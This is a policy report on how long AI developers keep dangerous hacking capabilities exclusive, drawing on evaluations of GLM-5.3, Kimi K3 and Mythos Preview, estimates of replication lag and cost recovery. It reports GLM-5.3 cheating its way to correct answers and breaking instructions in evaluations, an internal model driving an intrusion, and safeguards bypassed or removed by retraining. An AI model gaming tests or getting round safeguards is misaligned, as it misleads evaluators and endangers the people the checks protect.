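# How long AI developers should keep dangerous capabilities to themselves before release

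## What is being withheld, from whom, and what counts as release

An exclusive period is the time during which only an AI model's developer, and those the developer chooses, can use one of the model's capabilities. It matters most for dual-use capabilities, which can serve both attack and defence, or both harm and benefit. The usual example is finding flaws in software. A model that can find an unknown flaw in an operating system and write code to exploit it is valuable to the people who maintain that system and to anyone who wants to break into it.

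A developer that finishes training such a model has to decide how long to keep it to itself, whom to give access first, and when to give access to everyone else. If it opens access too early, attackers get the capability before anyone has fixed the flaws the model can find. If it waits too long, defenders go without a tool they need, while well-equipped attackers may build, buy or steal an equivalent.

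*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into the aspect of the model on offer (such as its code or outputs), the style of access (asking it questions, inspecting it or retraining it) and the group that receives it. A developer can give one group one kind of access this month and hold everything else back for a year. People often argue about release as a choice between open and closed models, but that distinction is too coarse for setting a date.

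### What a developer can withhold

The most obvious thing to withhold is the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights file and enough computing power can run the model, change it and pass it on.

A developer can also keep the file and still let people use the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, bases his case on a model being both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. The developer can lend the tool without handing over the information. He calls this controlled use structured access, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, either through the model's own training or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Both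 work best under hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests. The developer can then monitor what users do, close an account or remove a capability.

Releasing only part of the information does not achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could either find replacement code online and run the full chatbot, or not run it at all. Shevlane concludes that there is no way to share part of this kind of technical know-how so that readers learn enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

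Developers can separately withhold the training method, which includes the code, data, settings and computing set-up used to produce the weights. Keeping the method secret slows rival developers more than it affects users, and the secrecy lasts only until someone else works the method out. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* examines how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread among developers in the early 2020s. OpenAI had not published the software it used to train GPT-3, so other researchers had to spend time filling the gap with public code called Megatron-LM. Meta, AI21 Labs and others then used that code for their own models. Trade secrecy law protects valuable information while its owner keeps it secret, but it gives no remedy against independent work like this.

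A developer can withhold even the knowledge that a capability exists. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places a system known only to a select group inside the developer at the closed end of its scale. Knowing that a capability exists helps rivals because they learn that an expensive line of work can succeed. Cottier's best guess is that knowing of GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether insider knowledge, the published paper or the excitement afterwards caused the speed-up, and the figure is one analyst's judgement about one model. Developers commonly announce a dangerous capability but decline to release the model, which keeps the weights and their use private but may still save rivals several months. If a developer keeps the capability secret, however,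 defenders cannot prepare for it.

### The steps of release, and which of them a developer can undo

Solaiman counts six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For a dangerous capability, a five-step scale that divides hosted access by whether the safeguards are on is more useful.

| Step | Who can use the capability | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Yes, by shutting the model down |
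| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has chosen, often defenders | Yes, if they use the developer's servers; no, if they hold copies of the weights |
| Hosted access with safeguards | The public, except for requests that the safeguards block | Yes, for future use |
| Hosted access without safeguards | Anyone with an account, for any request | Yes, for future use |
| Open weights | Anyone able to download and run the file | No |

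Internal use is on the list because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's investigation identified an internal research model as the main driver of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Developers can also release one model at two levels of access at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a model that the company released in two forms on June 9, 2026. The public received Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. A small number of partners received Mythos 5, a later model in the same line as Claude Mythos Preview, with fewer safeguards for defensive security work.

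A developer can withdraw hosted access, as Anthropic did with the same two models. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 to the public on July 1, as *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported. But a developer cannot take back what users obtained before access was withdrawn. Users still know about any flaws they found, and a rival may have trained its own model on the outputs, a practice known as distillation.

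A developer cannot reverse partner access once partners hold copies of the weights. Solaiman notes that developers cannot fully monitor whether recipients pass weights on. Stability AI meant to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

Open weights are parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Publishing the weights also removes most safeguards, since request filters, identity checks and usage monitoring all run on the developer's servers. A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Filtering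 hazardous material out of the training data lasts better because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned, though a user can still supply the missing information at the time of use. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight release by the most that a well-resourced team could extract from the model after retraining it, which is hard to predict from its behaviour on release day.

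Commey argues that removable safeguards still deter casual misusers, even though sophisticated ones remove them. But Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and republish the result for everyone else. The deterrent effect therefore depends on how easily people can find and run these modified versions.

Some developers move through the steps very quickly. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai gave its GLM-5.3 model to selected security partners and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. Tse and colleagues cite this as staged release in practice, though Z.ai co-wrote their framework. Two weeks is long enough to run tests, but it is much less clear that it is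 long enough to repair software.

### Dangerous capabilities and protective techniques

Some of what developers keep secret is not dangerous, including protective techniques they build alongside a capability, such as the misuse filters that block harmful requests to a hosted model. The filters on Fable 5 include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an interaction and stop the model from answering when a request looks like part of an attack. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

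Secrecy affects dangerous capabilities and protective techniques differently. Keeping a capability exclusive delays both attackers and defenders, so there is a trade-off. Keeping a filter's design exclusive mainly delays other developers who would have used it to protect their own models, and an attacker blocked on one model can switch to the least protected model of similar ability. The case for keeping a protective technique exclusive for a long time is therefore mostly commercial, because a filter that makes fewer mistakes makes a better product.

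Developers have a security reason to keep part of a safeguard private. An attacker who knows exactly what a filter blocks can write requests that narrowly avoid it, so a developer might share the design and withhold the operating details. Anthropic has gone partway toward this kind of sharing. It has pledged to share new safeguards with US government partners for independent testing, and it is drafting a common scale with other companies for how serious a bypass is. But sharing a safeguard with a government tester is much narrower than sharing it with rivals, and it does not protect the rivals' users.

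A few techniques are borderline cases. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which capabilities. Knowing this would help developers filter their data, but it would also let everyone else work out what to put back in. A useful test is what somebody could do with the technique alone, and an attacker can do very little with just a misuse filter.

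### Replication lag, cost-recovery time and the time defenders need

For the capability itself, the right length of an exclusive period turns on three durations.

Replication lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in one developer's model and its appearance in another's. It limits what a developer can achieve by keeping a capability to itself, because after the lag the developer controls only one of several sources. The lag ends once people can get a substitute by any means. A substitute is another model good enough for the same specific task. Commey notes that a model can be a substitute for finding flaws without being one for carrying out an intrusion unaided. One model can therefore have several replication lags.

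Cost-recovery time is how long a model takes to earn gross profits equal to its development cost. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of running the model, mainly computing. Cost-recovery time measures the developer's finances, not the model's danger. Restricting access brings a developer subscription revenue, usage data and dependent customers, and Commey points out that it does so whether or not it improves security.

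A developer can give defenders a head start with a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders can use a capability before the public can. The time defenders need starts when they first use the capability and ends when protection is working. In that time, they have to find a flaw, somebody has to write and check a repair, and the organisations that run the software have to install it.

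Replication lag runs from the day the capability first appears, even if no outsider knows about it. But cost recovery begins only with the first paying customer, and the defenders' time begins only when they get access. A developer that uses a model only internally for three months has used up three months of its lead without earning anything from customers or giving outside defenders any time to work.

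The durations also need not be the same. Suppose rivals need five months to match a capability, defenders need eight to protect themselves, and the developer needs fourteen to recover its costs. Attackers may already be using a rival's model during the defenders' last three months of work. A fourteen-month exclusive period would last six months longer than the defenders need.

### Why the actor and the step have to be named

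A recommendation that the developer wait six months is incomplete, because the same wait delays different people by different amounts. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with modest computing power, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. A developer that hosts its model can admit some of these groups and refuse others, while one that releases the weights openly gives all of them access at once.

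Commey gives the point a simple mathematical form. Suppose that actor *i* finds substitutes at a constant rate λᵢ per year, so that the average wait is 1/λᵢ years. The probability that the actor still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λᵢt). If the capability is worth qᵢ to that actor, then releasing the model now adds, at time *t*,

qᵢ × e^(−λᵢt)

to what the actor would have expected to have anyway. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If the capability is equally useful to both, immediate release adds about 39% of its full value to the attackers at the one-year mark and about 50% to the defenders. At two years the figures are 15% and 25%. Opportunistic attackers have almost no route to a substitute, so release adds nearly the full value for them at either date.

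On those numbers, withholding the model for a year deprives defenders of more capability than it does sophisticated attackers, and shuts out opportunists almost entirely. Commey chose the rates as illustrations rather than estimating them from data. The constant rate also rules out common shocks, such as a rival publishing weights that give everyone the capability on the same day. Even if the exact figures are wrong, the effect of withholding still depends on the actor. An exclusive period may achieve very little against an intelligence service with its own models, but it works for as long as it lasts against people who will only ever use what they can download.

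When the exclusive period ends depends as much on the release step as on the actor. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which settles whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on the resources and skill needed to use it. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but Commey records that the guidance for the model recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. The exclusive period therefore ended on July 16 for somebody content with an account, and on July 27 for a company that had the chips and wanted to retrain the model. It did not end on either date for a small hospital that cannot send its data to an outside server and cannot afford the chips.

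## Estimating how soon others will match the capability

A basic estimate of replication lag is D − T, where D is the date an open-weight model comes out and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this rule to a general index of model ability. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on that index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

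The rule measures how long ago the leading models passed the level that open models have now reached. It doesn't predict when an open model will match Fable 5, the best closed model on the index, which scored 60. A developer with a new capability needs to know how long others will take to match it. Past lags are a reasonable guide while everyone advances steadily, but they can be misleading after an unusually large jump, which is the usual reason for holding a model back.

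The developer can get a better estimate than an average taken from elsewhere by testing rival models for the capability it is worried about. It chooses a task, sets the score at which another model would count as a substitute, and runs the same test on each serious rival release. If a release falls short, the lag is longer than the time that has passed so far. The first release to reach the score sets an upper limit on the lag.

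### AISI's study of hacking skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a direct measurement of the lag between open-weight and closed models in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

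AISI used two kinds of test. One kind, narrow tasks, each call for a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The study used 70 of them: 18 for people with technical training but little security knowledge, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

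The cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack unaided. AISI reported most fully on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model that had performed about as well and compared the release dates.

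| Open model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (it fell below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate is that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had given 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and V4-Pro's lag on the network attack falls outside the headline range. V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not among the best closed models at hacking even then, so the best closed models must have passed V4-Pro's level earlier still.

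AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. Also, when a model stalls halfway through an attack, the result does not show whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on one overstates what a model could do to a well-run company. However, AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

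The open model GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models of February, but AISI also warned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of April 2026. That month, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so the true costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker can make more than 40 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which partly makes up for V4-Pro being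 less reliable.

### Why other measurements give different lags

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. Its list of work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, dates this finding to May 2026. An estimate from October 2025 was about three months, so the general lag Epoch measured grew slightly, while the hacking lag AISI measured shrank over roughly the same period. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drawing on outside data, had put the general lag at four to eight months.

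One reason for the disagreement is that open developers lag further behind in some areas than in others. Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. A developer that applies the general figure of four months to hacking could easily underestimate the lag by two to three months.

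Estimates of the lag also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests, and concluded that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that holds generally, a lag of four months on public tests would be closer to eight on private ones. The paper also warns that private tests can overstate the lag. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

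A lag measured on a small computing budget may be a poor guide to what a patient attacker can do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 hacking tasks. Lyptus rated each model by how long a human expert would need for tasks the model could complete half the time, and found that open models trailed by about 5.7 months. GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. On Lyptus's figures, task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress, which is more than the lag. AISI's pairs on the narrow tasks are more reliable in this respect, since they stayed the same when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

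The largest differences come from the threshold the tester chooses, as with Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint preliminary evaluation of K3 a week after its July 16 launch (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards credit for each stage the model completes in turning a flaw into a working exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

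The top stage of ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models, but it finished the whole attack once in ten runs. K3 had therefore caught up with the first closed models to finish the attack if a single complete success is enough, but it was well behind if an attack needs to work most of the time.

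Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows the same split. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in its suite of multi-stage attacks. Closed models first did so in early 2026, so the lag by that standard was at most about half a year. K3 solved no challenges in Irregular's hardest suite, where models look for unknown flaws in real software.

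In the joint evaluation, Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests the two institutes could run, and they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the US models' safeguards. This is appropriate for measuring replication lag, which concerns what a developer's model can do, but it exaggerates the difference between what the public could get from K3 and from a US model, because the public versions of the US models block much of this work.

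### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier models in a field that was already moving fast. The time until an open-weight model matched it is the closest thing we have to a test of how long a developer can keep a major hacking capability to itself.

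K3 came out 100 days after the announcement and could not take any of the V8 flaws as far as arbitrary code execution. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was unveiled on a Friday in mid-August (August 14), 129 days after the announcement. Anthropic then ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview through ExploitBench. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

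For writing browser exploits, then, the lag was between 100 and 129 days from one announcement to the other. The lower limit is less certain than it looks, because different teams tested K3 and GLM-5.3. But if K3 had been as good as GLM-5.3, it would have had only about a 1 in 200 chance of failing all 41 tasks.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open releases are dangerous. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who carried out Anthropic's tests, cite an assessment by the US centre that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That ranking does not show whether it equals Mythos Preview. Lambert's agreement in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold is more persuasive, because he thinks people exaggerated the danger of open models.

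Barry's figure is harder to reconcile with full parity, because six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but remained behind it across a wider range of hacking tasks. Testers also need to check how a model gets its answers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular found the model succeeding at multi-stage attacks, but also breaking its instructions in separate evaluations. Counting answers obtained that way as real successes would make the lag look too short. As of the end of October 2026, an open model seems to have matched Mythos Preview at one of its most worrying skills within about four months, but not to have clearly matched it overall.

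The last part of the gap closed quickly, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on an average catch-up time. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek. In Anthropic's own test of exploit writing, GLM-5.2 completed none of a sample of 100 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 4%. CAISI, the US centre, had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Someone who tested only GLM-5.2 in June would have had little reason to expect a near match for Mythos Preview in August.

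### Closed rivals can catch up in weeks

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps it has recorded. Nobody can copy a model of that size in 16 days, so OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.5 long before the announcement. Secrecy does not slow a rival that is already close to the same capability.

By the K3 evaluation in July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten runs. The leading model also kept changing. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the range than Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was then about a month old.

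A developer should estimate separately how soon a closed rival will match the capability and how soon somebody will publish comparable weights or sell unrestricted access. Once a closed rival has the capability, customers can buy it elsewhere, and the first developer can no longer charge as if it were the only seller. Attackers gain much less if the rival also vets its users and blocks dangerous requests. The commercial value of exclusivity may therefore be largely gone within weeks, while most of its security value lasts until comparable weights or unrestricted access become available.

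### What happened to GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on February 14, 2019 but withheld the full version, saying people might misuse it to produce deceptive text at scale. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and published the full weights on November 5, 264 days after the announcement. Commey calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. But in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model, two Brown University researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size replica that anyone could download.

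Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, had a similar history, although the company's reasons were largely commercial. DeepMind described the system in *Nature* on May 8, 2024 without releasing the code, and many scientists objected. It released the code on November 11, about six months later. By then, Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery had built their own versions from the published description.

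In both cases outsiders took roughly half a year or less, but they had a detailed paper to work from, so these cases are better evidence about the effect of publishing a method than about how long a secret method would last. Both models were also small enough for a modest team to train, and the lag can be much longer when a model is expensive. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Meta's Llama 3 405B. After OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the first really capable open equivalent, DeepSeek-R1, followed in about four months, although it did not fully catch up.

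### Adding up the routes to a substitute

Someone who wants a withheld capability can develop it independently, perhaps with help from published research. They can also train a model on the original's outputs, steal its weights, or buy access through an intermediary. Or they can wait for another developer, perhaps in a country whose government does not restrict such releases, to publish a comparable model.

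Legal remedies aside, a developer has more direct control over distillation than over the other ways of matching a capability, because anyone copying a model this way needs its outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. According to The Decoder, this could explain why K3 does so well on general tests but so poorly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of exploit writing.

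That explanation is plausible, but the scores do not prove it. K3 would have the same scores if Moonshot had put less effort into teaching it to write exploits. Because of the suspension in June, Fable 5 was also open to the public for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, so its outputs could have shaped only a late stage of K3's training. And even if filters did limit K3, Z.ai still produced a strong exploit writer a month later, so a developer should treat filters as slowing one route to the capability.

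To estimate the total wait, the developer needs to combine the routes. Commey's model does this by giving each route its own constant rate, just as it gave one to each actor. When the routes are independent, the first one to succeed ends the wait, and the overall rate is the sum of the separate rates:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

Suppose independent work would take 12 months on average, a foreign release 6 months and theft 24 months. The rates are 1, 2 and 0.5 a year, which add up to 3.5. The expected wait is 1/3.5 of a year, or about 3.4 months. This is shorter than the average for even the fastest route because a slower route sometimes comes first.

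The sum also shows how much time the developer would gain by closing a route. Perfect protection against theft would lower the total rate to 3 and lengthen the expected wait to 4 months, about 17 days longer. Preventing the foreign release would lengthen it to 8 months, but the developer can't do that. In this example, better security hardly changes the date, although the developer may have other good reasons to guard its weights.

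These numbers are illustrative, and the method makes two assumptions that often fail. First, it treats the routes as independent. If the independent team and the foreign developer are both waiting for the same research result, they are closer to a single route, and counting only the faster one gives a total rate of 2.5 and a wait of 4.8 months. Second, it assumes that a route is as likely to succeed in the first week as in any later week. In the example, that gives a 25% chance of a substitute within the first month, which is far too high for a team that starts from nothing on the day of the announcement, because collecting data and training a model take time. The figure is more plausible when a competitor already has a similar model in training, as the release of GPT-5.5 shows.

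Withholding a capability can also change how quickly others match it. In Commey's model, attackers and defenders choose how hard to look for a substitute, and they look harder when the capability is worth more to them. A developer that announces an extraordinary capability and then refuses access to it gives everyone else more reason to seek it elsewhere, so an estimate based on how quickly people copied ordinary models may be too long.

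### Release dates and the time an attacker needs

All the lags above are measured from one model's release or announcement to another's, so they don't show how long a given attacker needs to get the capability. An intelligence service that steals the weights could have it before any public substitute exists, or even before the developer announces the model, and public release records would not show this.

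Most attackers will be slower, because after an open model comes out they have to hear about it, get it running and learn to use it. Commey represents this as a separate delay that can vary between actors. It could be long for a model as demanding as K3 and very short for a smaller one. In one of Anthropic's tests, the lighter GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit after running for eight hours. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. The model's own safeguards would add little to the delay, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past those of GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

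A working exploit is only part of an attack. Lambert gives the example of a Firefox flaw that GLM-5.3 turned into a way to copy files from a visitor's computer, but the attacker would still have to set up a website and get the victim to visit it. A few weeks earlier, he had pointed out that there was little public evidence of harm more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. He became less confident during October, when researchers disclosed a wave of serious flaws in widely used software and reports of hacking increased. Nobody has shown how much of that activity involved GLM-5.3. The lack of evidence in the first month may only mean that attackers were still learning to use the model.

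A developer therefore needs separate estimates for different groups. It should assume that the lag for a state with its own AI programme is close to zero, unless it has evidence to the contrary. A skilled criminal group has to wait roughly until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, and then needs time to put them to use. People who depend on ready-made tools have to wait until somebody else has built and shared one.

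## Calculating when development costs are recovered

In its simplest form, cost-recovery time is

T = C / g

where C is the cost of developing the model and g is the gross profit it earns each month. A model that cost $600 million and earns $100 million a month after running costs pays for itself in six months. The hard part is deciding what belongs in C and g, because AI companies report costs and revenue for the whole company, and a model shares its research, staff and customers with the models before and after it.

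### OpenAI's GPT-5

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried to calculate this for GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, using press reports and OpenAI's public statements. They published the study through Epoch AI in January and revised it in March, when new information led them to raise their estimate of running costs.

GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. Over those four months OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to serve users. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, or $500 million a month. For the development cost, Sevilla and colleagues counted what OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) between the release of its earlier model o3 in April and the launch of GPT-5, which was about $5 billion. At that rate, recovery takes

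$5 billion / $0.5 billion a month = 10 months.

GPT-5 was OpenAI's top model for only four months, long enough to earn back about 40% of its development cost. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

The ten-month estimate could easily be wrong. The study gives a 90% interval of 25% to 45% for OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. Recovery would take about 7 months at a 45% margin and about 13 months at 25%. The development cost is even less certain. If it included all of the $15 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D in 2025, recovery would take 30 months.

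The $6 billion covers everything OpenAI sold in those months, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, because OpenAI's finances are public only at company level. The calculation therefore overstates GPT-5's profit. If GPT-5 earned 70% of the gross profit, for example, it would need about 14 months to recover its development costs.

Sevilla and colleagues also added GPT-5.2 to the calculation. It brought in about another $2 billion of gross profit in its first three months, but they estimated the combined development cost at more than $7 billion. That left OpenAI about $3 billion short. At February's rate of $700 million a month, it would have needed a little over four more months, so it would again have recovered these costs about 11 months after GPT-5's launch.

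### When rivals push the price down

Dividing development cost by monthly profit is accurate only if profit stays the same, but a developer usually has to cut its price once customers can get something similar elsewhere. A price cut reduces profit by a larger percentage than it reduces the price, because running costs don't fall with the price. If OpenAI had charged 10% less for the same usage, its revenue would have fallen from $6 billion to $5.4 billion and its gross profit from $2 billion to $1.4 billion. Recovering the development cost would then have taken about 14 months.

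If gross profit shrinks steadily at a rate d per month, the model's total gross profit after T months is (g/d)(1 − e^(−dT)). Setting that equal to the development cost gives

T = −ln(1 − dC/g) / d

With GPT-5's figures, recovery takes 10 months if profit stays constant, about 14 if profit falls by 5% a month, and 20 if it falls by 8% a month. If profit falls by 10% or more a month, OpenAI never recovers the model's cost, however long it keeps selling it. The same threshold applies to any model that would take 10 months to recover its cost at constant profit.

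Profit may also drop suddenly when one strong rival appears, so a developer should compare its recovery time with the replication lag for the same model. If a rival halves GPT-5's profit after four months, OpenAI has earned $2 billion by then and needs another 12 months at $250 million a month to earn the remaining $3 billion, for a total recovery time of 16 months.

A developer that lowers its prices can still earn as much if usage rises enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, while the company kept its margins. At the same percentage margin, Anthropic earns about 40% less per task, so customers would have to run about two-thirds more tasks for it to earn as much as before.

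### The claim that each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI companies look unprofitable only because of how they add up their accounts. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. That year it spends $10 billion on a third. The company therefore loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. Yet if each model were a separate company, the first two would each have earned twice what they cost to train.

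Sam Altman of OpenAI has made a similar claim, and the logic is sound but incomplete. A company can recover the cost of every model it makes and still lose money each year if each new model costs much more than the last.

Amodei's example leaves out running costs, though he acknowledges them. Revenue of twice the training cost covers that cost within a year only if the gross margin is at least 50%. At OpenAI's margin of about a third, the 2023 model would recover $67 million of its $100 million training cost in a year and all of it in 18 months. The example also includes only the cost of training, while Sevilla and colleagues include all the research done in the months before launch.

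They reply to Amodei and Altman that GPT-5 probably made a gross profit, but that other developers' models and OpenAI's next model overtook it too soon for that profit to cover its development costs. Dubach similarly argues that if an open model reaches a similar level after six months, the period of high prices on which the example depends may never arrive.

But GPT-5 is only one model, and Sevilla and colleagues do not treat its shortfall as proof of a bad investment. A model that loses money can still attract customers and investors, and some of its research will be used in later models. They think AI companies may well become profitable as running costs fall and business customers become harder for rivals to win over. The study shows that a developer can't assume its current model will recover its cost before the next one arrives.

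### What counts as a cost

The recovery time for GPT-5 depends heavily on accounting choices. The table starts from the ten-month estimate and changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Development cost | Gross profit per month | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | $5 billion | $500 million | 10 months |
| Leave research staff out of development | $3.5 billion | $500 million | 7 months |
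| Count the staff who run the products | $5 billion | $250 million | 20 months |
| Treat free users as marketing | $5 billion | About $1 billion | 5 months |
| Deduct Microsoft's share of revenue | $5 billion | $200 million | 25 months |

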